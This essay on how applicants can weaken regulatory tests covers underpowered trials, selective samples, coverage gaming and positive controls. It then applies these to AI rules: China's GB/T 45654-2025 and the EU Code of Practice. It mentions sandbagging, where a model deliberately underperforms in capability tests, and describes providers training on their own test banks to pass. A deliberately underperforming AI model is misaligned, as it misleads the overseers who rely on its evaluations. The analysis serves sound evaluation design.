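Even where a stricter cutoff works, it burdens good applicants. Suppose a trial gives a working drug an 80% chance of passing and a useless drug a 2.5% chance. If the regulator tightens the cutoff so that only 0.5% of useless drugs pass, the working drug's chance falls to 59%, and its maker needs about 49% more subjects to get back to 80%. Reporting every run and registering the analysis cost an honest company far less and don't make a working drug more likely to fail.

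## How do applicants get past a rule on test design?

Reporting and registration rules stop an applicant from hiding failed runs or choosing its analysis late. An applicant can obey those rules, formally meet every other requirement, and still run a test that is unlikely to find anything wrong. How it does so depends on whether the design rule sets a minimum power, sample size or coverage.

### Convenient assumptions

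To calculate power, someone has to assume how large the effect is and how much the results vary. Nobody knows either figure for certain before the test, and the applicant usually supplies both. For a trial that compares the average outcome in two groups, the usual formula is:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, Δ is the assumed difference between the groups, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.842.

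Suppose a company is testing a blood pressure drug, and patients' readings have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company assumes that the drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, it needs about 63 patients in each group for 80% power. If it assumes 10 points, it needs about 16, because doubling the assumed difference cuts the required number to a quarter. But if the drug really lowers blood pressure by 5 points, the smaller trial has only about 29% power. Halving the assumed standard deviation would shrink the trial just as much.

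Designing a test to detect only a large effect often backfires on the company in a benefit trial, but it helps the applicant in a rule-out test. In the earlier example, the test needed about 79 fires to have an 80% chance of detecting an alarm that fails in 20% of fires. If the maker persuades the regulator that only a 30% failure rate matters, the same formula gives 25 fires. With 25 fires, the alarm must fail at least six times before its failure rate is significantly above 10%. An alarm that fails 20% of the time then passes 62% of the time, compared with 18% in the larger test.

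Investigators can also start from the number of patients they can recruit and choose assumptions that make it look sufficient. In *Reporting of sample size calculation in randomised controlled trials*, Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues credit Schulz and Grimes with naming this practice the "sample size samba". Charles and colleagues could not tell how common it was, because investigators and statisticians adjust the assumptions in conversation before anything is published.

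They reviewed 215 trials that six leading medical journals published in 2005 and 2006. In 145 of these, they could compare the assumed event rate or standard deviation in the control group with the observed one. The two differed by more than 30% in 45 trials and by more than 50% in 24. The assumptions were too high about as often as they were too low, which suggests that the errors came more from poor guesses than from deliberate manipulation.

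In an earlier study, *Underpowering in randomized trials reporting a sample size calculation*, Vickers (2003) compared planned and observed standard deviations in trials from four major journals. The observed standard deviation was larger than the planned one for 80% of outcomes, and about a quarter of the trials needed five times as many patients as planned. A trial that needs five times its planned sample for 80% power has only about 24% power at its planned size. Vickers blames researchers for not understanding that a standard deviation from one group of patients is an imprecise estimate. In the trials that Charles and colleagues reviewed, the planned standard deviation was typically somewhat larger than the observed one, so the direction of the error isn't settled.

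Neither study can check the assumed size of the treatment effect, which was the assumption in the blood pressure example. When a trial finds a smaller effect than planned, the investigators may have assumed too large an effect, or the result may be due to chance. But Charles and colleagues did look at the reasons investigators gave. Of 186 reports that stated an expected effect, only 50 justified it, and only seven of those argued that the effect would matter to patients. Most of the trials had public funding, and their investigators weren't trying to satisfy a regulator's power rule. An applicant with more to gain would have at least as much freedom in choosing the effect to assume.

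A regulator can remove some of this freedom by setting the size of the effect a study must be able to detect, as the FDA did for generic drugs when it required power to detect a 20% difference. Variation is harder to fix in advance because it depends on the patients. The FDA's old rule used the variation measured in the finished study, so a company gained nothing by assuming too little beforehand. A regulator can also require a number of events instead of a number of patients. Ruling out an 80% increase in heart risk takes about 122 events whether 1% or 2% of patients have one each year. A company that assumed 2% when the true rate was 1% would have to follow its patients for twice as long as planned.

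The regulator also needs the assumptions on file before the test. Of the trials that Charles and colleagues reviewed, 113 were in a public registry, and none of those entries gave the assumptions behind the sample size. Another 31 trials had a separate design article that gave them, but in 16 of these, the final report gave different assumptions.

### Padded samples

A minimum sample size doesn't depend on assumptions, and a regulator can check it by counting. It can also deter bluffing by making each attempt expensive. But an applicant may be able to meet the minimum with cases that add little information.

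A maker can meet a rule requiring 300 fires by setting up 30 different fires and repeating each one ten times. If the repeats nearly always give the same result, with a correlation of 0.9, the 300 fires provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. A run with no failures then rules out only failure rates of about 9% or more, whereas 300 independent fires would rule out rates of 1% or more.

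The maker can also fill the sample with easy cases. Suppose its alarm misses 2% of flaming fires and 30% of smouldering ones. If a third of home fires smoulder, the alarm misses about 11% of them, which is over the 10% limit. In a test with 270 flaming fires and 30 smouldering ones, it would miss only about 14, or 4.8%. The alarm would pass even if the rule required the upper confidence bound on its miss rate to be below 10%.

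### Picking the sample from a larger one

An applicant can also collect more cases than it needs and submit only the best. Suppose an alarm fails in 15% of fires. If its maker tests it on 130 fires and submits the best 100, the alarm has a more than 99% chance of a perfect score. A regulator who didn't know about the other 30 fires would conclude that the alarm fails in at most 3% of fires. A regulator who knew about them could conclude only that it fails in at most about 30%, because it could have failed in all 30.

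Selection doesn't always destroy this much information. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask whether an evaluator learns more from the best n of k results or from n results picked at random. They assume that the evaluator knows k and adjusts its cutoff accordingly. The answer depends on how chance affects the results.

Suppose a useless product scores 0 on average, a good one scores 2, and chance variation has a standard deviation of 1. The regulator sees one score and sets the cutoff so that a useless product has a 5% chance of passing. In the first column of the table, the variation follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. In the second, it follows an exponential distribution, which produces very high scores more often.

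| What the regulator sees | Chance that a good product passes, normal variation | Chance that a good product passes, exponential variation |
|---|---|---|
| One score picked at random | 64% | 37% |
| The best of five scores | 90% | 32% |

With normal variation, the best of five scores is a more reliable guide than a single random score. Extremely high scores are so rare that the best scores tend to fall close together, and the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.67. With exponential variation, the best score is often a fluke, and the standard deviation rises to 1.21. With the Gumbel distribution, which lies between these two, taking the best score raises every product's result by the same amount on average, and the regulator loses nothing.

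This comparison holds the number of reported results fixed. If the regulator saw all five scores, a good product with normal variation would pass almost every time. Selection therefore seems useful only when examining each result takes a lot of time or money, as in an exam where students choose which questions to answer. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if extra data are cheap enough for the applicant to collect, and the distribution has a thin enough upper tail, an evaluator can do better by accepting one selected result than by paying to examine a random sample of any size.

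The regulator also has to know how many results the applicant collected. If it doesn't know that the score is the best of five and keeps its original cutoff, 23% of useless products pass, the same as with five separate attempts. Not knowing can occasionally help a regulator whose cutoff was too strict. With the best of two scores, useless products pass 10% of the time instead of 5%, but good products with normal variation pass 87% of the time instead of 64%. As the number of hidden results grows, however, every product passes. Di Tillio and colleagues conclude that substantial uncertainty about the number tends to hurt the evaluator, though they leave the general case open.

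How the applicant selects results also matters. If it submits the best ten out of 100, the regulator knows that the other 90 were lower. If it instead discards every result below some line and doesn't say how many, the regulator learns only how far the remaining ones are above the line. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that discarding results below a line makes the data less informative even when the variation is normally distributed.

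### Covering everything without checking much

A coverage rule could stop a maker from testing only with flaming fires. Software regulation has some of the most detailed coverage rules. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities use for aircraft software, requires developers to show that their tests have exercised the structure of the code. How thorough the tests must be depends on how much harm a failure could do.

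For the most critical software, the standard calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, or if the crew presses a test button. The weakest rule would ask only that the tests run every line of the program. A stronger one would ask that the warning come on in one test and stay off in another. MC/DC requires tests to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

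| Aircraft low | Gear up | Button pressed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | On |
| No | Yes | No | Off |
| Yes | No | No | Off |
| No | Yes | Yes | On |

The first row differs from the second only in altitude and from the third only in landing gear. The second differs from the fourth only in the button. The warning changes in each pair.

These tests can still miss a serious fault. Suppose the warning should come on below 500 feet, but the programmer typed 5,000. If the tests use altitudes of 100 and 30,000 feet, the faulty program passes every test, and the coverage is complete.

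Developers can now use tools that automatically generate tests to meet a coverage target. Gay points out in *To Call, or Not to Call* that a coverage rule sets the end point of testing but does not control how the tests reach it. Automated tools favour whatever raises coverage fastest.

In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues compared how well two kinds of tests find faults: tests generated to satisfy four coverage criteria, including MC/DC, and the same number of random tests. They used seven pieces of safety-critical software. Four came from commercial aircraft systems, one was a NASA model of a spacecraft docking, and two were parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients. They made up to 250 faulty versions of each, with one error per version.

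On the four aircraft systems, tests generated to satisfy three of the criteria did significantly worse than random tests. When the researchers checked only the program's final output, the generated tests found up to 40.6% fewer faults. On the other three systems, the generated tests matched or beat random ones but still generally found fewer than half of the faults. The infusion pump software also came with a set of real faults, and on those the generated tests did up to 93.4% worse.

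Coverage did help when the researchers generated a large set of random tests and then cut it down to a smaller set that still met the coverage criterion. These smaller sets sometimes found more faults than purely random sets of the same size, by up to 13.1%. The engineers who developed MC/DC had recommended this use of coverage, as a supplement to tests chosen for other reasons. Gay and colleagues expect that once a rule requires a coverage target, some developers will aim for it anyway because that is faster.

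Part of the problem is that a test can reach a fault without revealing it, because a wrong value inside a program may disappear before it affects the output. The fourth criterion in the study, Observable MC/DC, requires the effect of each condition to reach a point where the test can detect it. Tests built for this criterion generally did at least as well as random tests.

The study used one method of generating tests on seven programs, and certification requires more than coverage, including tests based on what the software is supposed to do. It therefore doesn't show that DO-178C fails in practice. Some other studies find that test suites with higher coverage tend to find more faults, while others find that much of this link disappears after allowing for the number of tests. That disagreement is a problem for a regulator who wants to treat coverage as evidence of effective testing.

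### Testing the test

A regulator can guard against many of these weaknesses by having the applicant run the same test on something known to have the effect, called a positive control. If the test misses that effect, the regulator should not trust a negative result for the applicant's product.

Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real effect its assay sensitivity. Suppose a trial finds similar results for a new painkiller and an old one. Both drugs may have worked, or the trial may have been run so badly that neither could show an effect. Adding a placebo group can show which happened. If the old drug clearly beats the placebo, the trial could detect a working painkiller, so its comparison of the two drugs is informative.

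Companies use the same idea to rule out a harm to heart rhythm. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the part of each heartbeat in which the heart's main chambers contract and then recover electrically. A longer interval can lead to a dangerous irregular rhythm that is too rare to show up reliably in most drug trials, so companies run a "thorough QT" study, usually in healthy volunteers, and measure the interval instead. The result is reassuring if the upper end of the confidence interval for the drug's effect is below 10 milliseconds.

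The cutoff applies to the upper confidence bound, so a company can't benefit from a small or noisy study. But it might benefit from measurements that are consistently too low. Suppose a drug lengthens the interval by 14 milliseconds, but the measuring method records only half of every change. The measured increase would be 7 milliseconds. With a standard error of 1.5, the upper end of the confidence interval would be about 9.5, and the drug would pass.

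To catch this, some volunteers take a control drug known to lengthen the interval, often the antibiotic moxifloxacin. ICH (2022), an international body that writes guidelines for drug regulators and companies, sets two conditions. The study must find a statistically significant increase with the control drug, and it must be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds, the level at which regulators become concerned. A company can meet the second condition with a control whose measured effect is clearly above 5 milliseconds, or with one whose effect is close to 5.

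Whichever it chooses, the control's effect should also be reasonably close to its usual size. In the example, a control that normally adds 12 milliseconds would appear to add only 6. That increase could still be statistically significant, but regulators would have reason to doubt the study because the effect would be half its usual size.

An applicant could try to get past this requirement by choosing a very strong control. A drug that adds 40 milliseconds would show up even in a study too crude to detect an increase of 10. ICH warns that a control with too large an effect may leave the study's sensitivity in doubt, and suggests looking at times when the control's effect is smaller. The applicant could also measure more carefully in volunteers who took the control. To prevent this, the people reading the heart traces should not know which volunteer a trace came from, when it was recorded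 or which treatment the volunteer received.

ICH now allows companies to rely on the relationship between a drug's concentration in the blood and the QT interval. They don't need a separate control if the concentrations in the study are high enough above those expected in patients, since any effect should then be larger and easier to detect. For drugs that can't reach such concentrations, *Can Bias Evaluation Provide Protection Against False-Negative Results in QT Studies* (2017) develops a way of detecting bias severe enough to hide a real effect, by deliberately introducing errors into QT measurements. Other companies have kept the control and saved money by using fewer volunteers, according to *Assay sensitivity in "Hybrid thorough QT/QTc (TQT)" study* (2019).

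The same approach would work for smoke alarms. A regulator could give the maker an alarm known to fail in 20% of typical home fires and require it to be tested beside the maker's alarm in all 100 test fires. If the known bad alarm failed only eight times, the fires were almost certainly too easy to detect, because the chance of so few failures in typical fires is less than one in 1,000. Software testers can similarly insert faults into a program and count how many their tests find, as Gay and colleagues did to measure the quality of their tests.

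A positive control doesn't protect against every trick. If the maker's alarm stays silent in 15 of 115 fires and the maker discards those 15, the known bad alarm may still fail at its usual rate in the other 100, so the control may not reveal the omission. The control also has to have the kind of defect the test is meant to detect. An alarm with a weak sensor can show whether the fires were hard enough to reveal weak sensors, but not whether the test would reveal an alarm that fails when its battery is low.

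### What the regulator has to see and judge

| Rule | What the regulator must see | What it must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum power | The assumptions, filed before the test, and the variation in the finished data | How small an effect still matters |
| Minimum sample | Every case the applicant ran, including those it didn't submit | Whether the cases are different enough and hard enough |
| Coverage | Which situations the tests exercised and what they checked in each | Which situations matter, and whether a fault there would show |
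| Positive control | Results for the control, measured in the same way as the product | Whether the control is similar enough to the danger, in kind and in size |

An applicant can file most of what is in the middle column, and a regulator can penalise an applicant that leaves something out. The items in the right-hand column require expertise in the product, which the applicant often knows better than the regulator does. A regulator that accepts the applicant's judgment on those items gives back much of the control the rule was supposed to provide.

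Drug regulators can make some of these judgments because they have decades of data. They know roughly how much moxifloxacin lengthens the QT interval because many earlier studies measured it. For a new kind of product, such as an AI model, there may be no case whose true result is so well established. The regulator would then have to build that record itself, or find someone other than the applicant to do it, before a positive control could show that a test was sensitive enough.

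## What happens when a regulator uses both?

Regulators often set a design rule and a result cutoff together, and the second rule can add a lot of protection, a little or none. The confidence-bound cutoff gave makers a reason to run a large test. The maker of the good smoke alarm chose to light 89 fires, so a minimum of 50 would have changed nothing for that maker. A raw-score cutoff gives makers no such reason, so adding a minimum can matter a great deal.

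### Thirty samples and an 80% line

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA published templates describing what evidence makers of antigen tests should submit for emergency authorisation. An antigen test checks a swab for proteins from the virus. Its sensitivity is the share of infected samples that it detects. Because the product is itself a test, "kit" below means the product and "study" means the maker's check of it.

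Health Canada's *FDA guidance* (2020), a copy of the October 2020 template, recommends a study with at least 30 positive and 30 negative samples, using a more sensitive laboratory test for comparison. The kit should detect at least 80% of the positives. These were recommendations, and makers could propose another approach.

The 80% cutoff applies to the raw score, so 24 detections in 30 meet it. The table shows how often kits of different quality would meet it in studies of different sizes.

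| Positive samples | Detections needed | 70% sensitive kit passes | 75% sensitive kit passes | 90% sensitive kit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 53% | 63% | 92% |
| 30 | 24 | 16% | 35% | 97% |
| 100 | 80 | 2% | 15% | Over 99% |

Without a minimum sample size, the maker of a 70% sensitive kit could test five samples and pass more often than not. A minimum of 30 samples cuts its chance of passing to 16% and slightly raises the good kit's chance. But a 75% sensitive kit still passes about one time in three.

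If the FDA had instead required the lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval to be above 70%, a maker could have passed with nine positive samples only by detecting all nine, which a 90% sensitive kit does 39% of the time. With 33 positives, the kit can miss up to five, and it passes 89% of the time. Its maker would therefore choose about as many samples as the FDA asked for, even without a rule on sample size. A 75% sensitive kit would pass the same study 13% of the time. However, the 90% sensitive kit would fail 11% of the time instead of 3%, and an agency short of kits in an emergency might reasonably reject the stricter requirement for that reason.

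Even with the confidence bound, the template's advice on which samples to use would still have been needed. Antigen tests are less likely to detect the virus in samples that contain little of it. Suppose a kit detects 95% of samples with a lot of virus and 30% of those with little. If all 30 positive samples contain a lot of virus, the kit is almost certain to pass. The template recommends that about 10% to 20% of samples be "low positives", which contain little virus. With three low positives among the 30, the kit passes 98% of the time, and with six, 77%. If 40% of infected people carry little virus, the kit would miss 31% of infections, yet it would usually pass with either three or six low positives.

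The template also says that stored samples should reflect the natural spread of virus levels, but a maker has some freedom in picking them. The October 2021 version of the FDA's *Template for Developers of Antigen Tests* keeps the minimum of 30 positives and recommends a prospective study of patients who represent the kit's intended users. A prospective study gives the maker less control over the mix of samples, but it costs more, since a study in which 2% of participants are infected needs about 1,500 people to find 30 positives.

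### Larger samples and smaller benefits

For a kit, more samples make the pass line harder to meet by luck. A trial meant to show a benefit behaves differently if its only cutoff is statistical significance, because a larger trial lets a smaller effect pass. In the earlier example of a blood pressure drug, patients' readings had a standard deviation of 10 points. The smallest observed difference that reaches significance at the two-sided 5% level is:

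smallest significant difference = 1.96 × 10 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of patients in each group. The last column of the table gives the chance of success for a drug that lowers blood pressure by only one point.

| Patients per group | Smallest significant difference | One-point drug passes |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 3.5 points | 8% |
| 250 | 1.8 points | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 61% |
| 2,000 | 0.6 points | 89% |

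A regulator who raised the minimum sample to keep good drugs from failing in small trials would also let through more drugs that barely work. Requiring an observed difference of at least three points, as well as a significant result, would prevent this. With 1,000 patients per group, the one-point drug would then almost never pass, while a five-point drug almost always would. With fewer than about 86 patients per group, the three-point cutoff has no effect, because any significant difference is already larger than that.

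A larger sample raises a trial's power but also lets a smaller benefit reach significance. Gupta, Innocenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of clinical trial sample size based on design utility*, propose that companies balance these effects with an index that divides power by the false-positive rate and multiplies the result by the smallest benefit that could reach significance. The index usually peaks at a moderate sample size. For a trial designed to detect an increase in response rate from 30% to 50%, the peak is at 89 patients per group, where power is about 80% and the smallest significant difference is about 14 percentage points.

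The index weighs power and benefit equally, a choice that does not come from the data. It can also accept a small benefit. For a single-group trial designed to raise the response rate from 30% to 40%, the index gives a sample size of 248 patients, and a response rate of 34.7% would count as success. A regulator who thinks that only an improvement of ten percentage points matters would still need to set a cutoff that requires it.

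Gupta and colleagues also compare two trials in stomach cancer. KEYNOTE-585, with 804 participants, lengthened median survival by 2.7 months and the median time before the disease progressed or another such event occurred by 10.5 months. It missed its pre-specified significance boundary and led to no approvals. REGARD, with 355 participants, lengthened median survival by 1.4 months, reached significance and led to approval. The comparison shows that a significance cutoff can favour the smaller of two estimated benefits. It doesn't show the effect of enrolling more patients, because the smaller trial was the one that reached significance.

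### Provisional approval in Germany

Since 2019, German law has let doctors prescribe certain health apps, with statutory health insurers paying for them. A company can apply for a permanent listing with a comparative study that shows a significant benefit. It can also take a fast track, using pilot data to get a provisional listing for a year while it completes that study.

*Adaptive Designs in Fast-Track Registration Processes* (Kluge and Brannath, 2025) examines two possible cutoffs for the pilot, both based on the German regulator's guide. One requires the estimated benefit to be at least the smallest that matters to patients, and the other requires it to be significant at a looser level than the one for a permanent listing. The guide suggests a two-sided level of 10%, which lets 5% of useless apps through.

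The example resembles an app that treats fatigue in people with multiple sclerosis. In it, the smallest benefit that matters is one point on a fatigue scale, and patients' scores have a standard deviation of 5.17. The table shows how often an app with no effect would meet the one-point cutoff, taken by itself.

| Pilot patients per group | Useless app reaches one point |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 50 | 17% |
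| 145 | 5% |
| 206 | 2.5% |

A cutoff on the size of the benefit protects insurers very little in a small pilot. Adding the 5% significance cutoff caps the risk whatever the pilot's size. Beyond 145 patients per group, the benefit cutoff is stricter than the significance cutoff. Beyond 206, it is also stricter than the significance test for a permanent listing, so there is no point in running a pilot that large.

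The two cutoffs can therefore give a serious applicant a reason to run a moderate-sized pilot, even without a rule on its size. Suppose the company expects a two-point benefit and a failed pilot would end its chances of a listing. To have an 80% chance of passing the pilot, it needs 84 patients per group, close to the 105 it would need for an immediate permanent listing. Kluge and Brannath consider a looser significance level of 15%, which would require only 48 per group.

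The company has less reason to run a large pilot if it can go on to the full study after a failed one. In an example with a smaller expected benefit, Kluge and Brannath find that a company using the 15% level and two separate studies might run a pilot with 18 or fewer patients per group. The full study would need 137 per group whatever the pilot found. The pilot would serve only to "gamble" for a year of payments, and a useless app would pass it up to 15% of the time.

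A looser cutoff makes the gamble more attractive, so deterring it takes a larger minimum sample. If a year's listing is worth €1 million and each pilot patient costs €1,000, the calculation used for drug trials shows that a minimum of 50 patients removes the expected profit from testing a useless app at a 5% cutoff. At a 15% cutoff, the minimum must be 150. These prices are invented, and Kluge and Brannath's results are also calculations, so neither shows how often app makers gamble.

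Another suggested way to discourage small pilots is to let the pilot data count towards the permanent listing. The company plans both stages in advance as one study with an overall limit on false positives. With 63 pilot patients per group in the two-point example, the average size of the second stage falls from 149 per group to about 50. A larger pilot then means the company needs fewer patients later, which is not the case under a minimum sample requirement.

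### China's standard for generative AI

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 regulates both how tests are designed and what results they must show, for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The tests check whether the content is acceptable to the authorities, including whether it is illegal, discriminatory or harmful to other people's rights. The standard came out in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, in May 2026.

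The prefix GB/T means the national standard is recommended, not mandatory. But the standard supports official filing and registration for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so providers may find it hard to ignore. CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and fast model releases.

The main text requires that at least 90% of a service's sampled output contain none of 31 listed types of risk. The methods for testing this are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The pass line is therefore firmer than the design rules that give it meaning. The appendix sets out these checks:

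| Check | Minimum question bank | Minimum questions drawn | Pass line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Content, judged by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last two checks protect the first two. A service that refused every question would score 100% on content because it would produce nothing objectionable, but it would fail the check on questions it should answer. That check covers topics such as Chinese history, culture and beliefs, along with gender, age and health, so a provider can't pass by blocking whole subjects.

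The sample of 1,000 questions also separates services just above the threshold from those just below it fairly well. If the questions are a random draw from a much larger pool, a service with a true rate of 88% passes one content check about 3% of the time. At 89%, it passes about 17% of the time, and at 91%, about 88%. Drawing more questions would make the check more precise, but the score would still be an average over the same mix of questions.

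The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of 17 types of risk and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so in a bank of 2,000 the provider can choose the types for the remaining 870. If a service fails every question in three of the 50-question types and passes all the others, it fails 150 questions and can expect a score of 92.5%. No rule caps the size of the bank, and with 4,000 questions the service could fail seven such types and expect about 91%.

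The refusal check may catch some of these services. It requires at least 20 questions on each of the same 17 types, so a service that answered every question it should refuse in three of them would refuse only about 88% of a 500-question bank. A service would still pass if it refused blatant requests but gave bad answers to ordinary questions, such as discriminatory answers about jobs or age.

The refusal check doesn't have to cover the other 14 types. Seven of these concern harm to other people, including dangers to their health, defamation and breaches of privacy. With 20 questions on each, a service could fail all 140 and still have an expected score of 93%. The minimum per type ensures that the bank includes these questions, but the pass line doesn't require the service to get any of them right.

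A pass line for each type would close the gap, but 90% would be too strict for groups of questions this small. If a provider ran the full bank with the minimum number of questions for each type, a service that was 95% acceptable in every type would clear all 31 lines only about 17% of the time. A 70% line would almost always pass that service, and at least 94% of the time it would catch a service that failed half the questions in any one type. The standard has no such pass line for each type, and drawing 1,000 questions from 2,000 leaves about ten on each of the smaller types, too few to apply one reliably.

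A floor would not determine who writes the questions. The standard's requirements are addressed to service providers, though supervisors and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. It doesn't require anyone independent of the provider to write the question bank. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft the standard. Company involvement is common in standard-setting, but it gave companies a say in how to test their own products.

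The standard also suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. It doesn't require that bank to be separate from the one used to check whether a service meets the 90% threshold. Suppose a service gives acceptable answers to 80% of risky questions in general, and its provider trains it on the first bank until it answers 99% of those questions acceptably. If 60% of the questions in the check come from that bank, the service scores about 91% and passes. The provider must update the test bank at least monthly, but the appendix doesn't specify how many questions must be new.

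A larger sample, wider coverage or a higher pass line would not fix this problem, because the provider could train on the additional questions too. An outside evaluator could avoid it by keeping a set of questions that the provider never sees. Training on risky questions is still worth encouraging, since it can make the service safer on questions outside the bank, but unseen questions are needed to measure how much of the improvement carries over.

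The second content check adds less than its size suggests, because it can draw on the same question bank and the software that judges the answers may miss some bad ones. If the software misses half of them, a service whose answers are 82% acceptable would score 91%, above the 90% the standard requires. The check by people would fail that service, so the software helps mainly when it spots something people overlook. The standard requires 90% in both checks of the service's output, but for training data it requires 98% in the software check and 96% in the check by people.

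### When does a second rule add anything?

A second rule is redundant if self-interested applicants who meet the first would meet the second anyway. A confidence-bound cutoff makes a minimum sample redundant if the trials are independent and a failed attempt is costly. The minimum is useful when attempts are cheap, as in the German pilots, or when the regulator is looking for harms it can't name in advance, as with diabetes drugs. A raw-score or no-difference cutoff always needs a minimum sample, and a significance cutoff for a benefit needs a minimum effect as well.

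A cutoff can also make a coverage rule redundant if the regulator applies the cutoff to each category separately. If the smoke alarm's upper bound had to be below 10% for each of the five kinds of fire, the maker would have to light at least 29 fires of each kind, or 145 in all, so the earlier rule requiring 20 of each would add nothing.

This makes it hard for good products to pass without a much larger test. An alarm that fails in 2% of every kind of fire would have only about a 5% chance of passing with 145 fires, because it could not fail in any of them. With 89 fires of each kind, or 445 in all, its chance would rise to about 84%. A regulator could instead set a looser bound in each category and a strict one overall. Either way, it would still have to decide which kinds of fire count as separate categories, which is itself a rule about the design of the test.

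## What do today's rules for testing AI capabilities regulate?

Few of the rules for testing what AI models can do set numerical requirements. China's GB/T 45654-2025 is an exception. It sets minimum sizes for question banks and a 90% pass mark, but it tests whether a service's answers are acceptable, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. For such dangerous capabilities, the European Union requires well-designed tests but sets no minimum sample size or statistical power, and it lets each developer choose its own cutoff. The US federal government offers voluntary advice on test design and has a voluntary agreement with six companies about checking their own safeguards.

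An AI model doesn't need approval from the EU or the US government before release, unlike a drug, which needs FDA approval. The developer runs the test, judges the result and decides whether to release the model, so it does the applicant's job and part of the regulator's.

### The EU's design rule

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. *Article 55* requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The article doesn't specify a protocol, a sample size or a required score.

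Developers can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the detailed requirements. A developer's evaluations must have internal validity (the results are accurate within the test itself) and external validity (the results are a guide to how the model behaves elsewhere). Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the results.

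The Code mentions sample size and statistical power only in its glossary, as examples of how a developer might show internal validity. The developer could use "large enough sample sizes" or measure the test's power, but it could instead rerun the test under different conditions or inspect the model's outputs in detail. The Code doesn't set a minimum sample size, a required level of power, or an effect that the test must be able to detect. A developer that ran 20 tasks and correctly reported 30% power would therefore have measured power, as the glossary suggests. The glossary also requires results to be "as accurate as scientifically possible", so the Commission could object to such a test, but it would have to argue this case by case.

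The Code is more specific about elicitation, meaning evaluators' efforts to draw out a model's best performance. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training for the task. These techniques must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms in a test. At a minimum, evaluators must draw out performance as well as the relevant attackers could, and give the model the tools that products built on it are likely to provide.

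Tying elicitation effort to attackers' abilities avoids setting a fixed number that would soon be out of date. But the developer also writes the risk scenarios that determine who the relevant attackers are, and a scenario about amateurs requires much less elicitation than one about a well-funded team.

The developer also chooses how to count attempts. If a model succeeds at a typical task 20% of the time, it scores about 20% with one attempt per task. It scores about 67% if evaluators count a task as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds. The higher figure better describes the success rate of an attacker who can check the result and try again. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirement with the reported practice of eight developers, and records this way of counting, known as pass@5, in some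 tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.

The chapter does give some numbers for resources. It suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most risks, and it lists qualifications for evaluators, such as a relevant PhD or three years of experience. Evaluators must also have enough computing power and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

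The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology beyond best practice. The required standard therefore rises as testing improves, without anyone amending the Code. However, a developer and the Commission can disagree about where the forefront is, and developers do much of the research that determines it.

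### Who chooses the cutoff?

The Code does require developers to set result cutoffs. A developer must define "systemic risk tiers" for each of four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it may release the model only if the risk is.

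Reaching a tier doesn't automatically block a release. The developer has to describe in advance which safeguards each tier calls for, and it can reassess the risk once those safeguards are in place. A developer therefore usually has less to lose from a bad result than a drug company whose trial fails. The developer still has some reason to prefer a weak test, because safeguards cost money and can make a model less useful or delay its release.

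A tier can also be defined without a numerical test result. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework placed a model at its "High" level for biological and chemical risk if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Applying that threshold requires deciding which novices to test, how many, on what tasks, and how much help is meaningful, and each of those decisions can change the result.

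The Code requires developers to add a safety margin when they apply their criteria, partly to allow for weak elicitation. Suppose a developer sets a tier at solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its model solves 80 of 200 tasks, or 40%, with ordinary prompts, and the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 46%. The model is below the tier even if the developer compares that upper end, rather than the 40% score, with the 50% line. But if better tools would have raised the model's true success rate to 55%, the test has understated its ability by far more than the interval allows for. A five-point safety margin would lower the line to 45%, just enough for the upper end to cross it. A three-point margin would lower it only to 47%, and the model would still be below the tier. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

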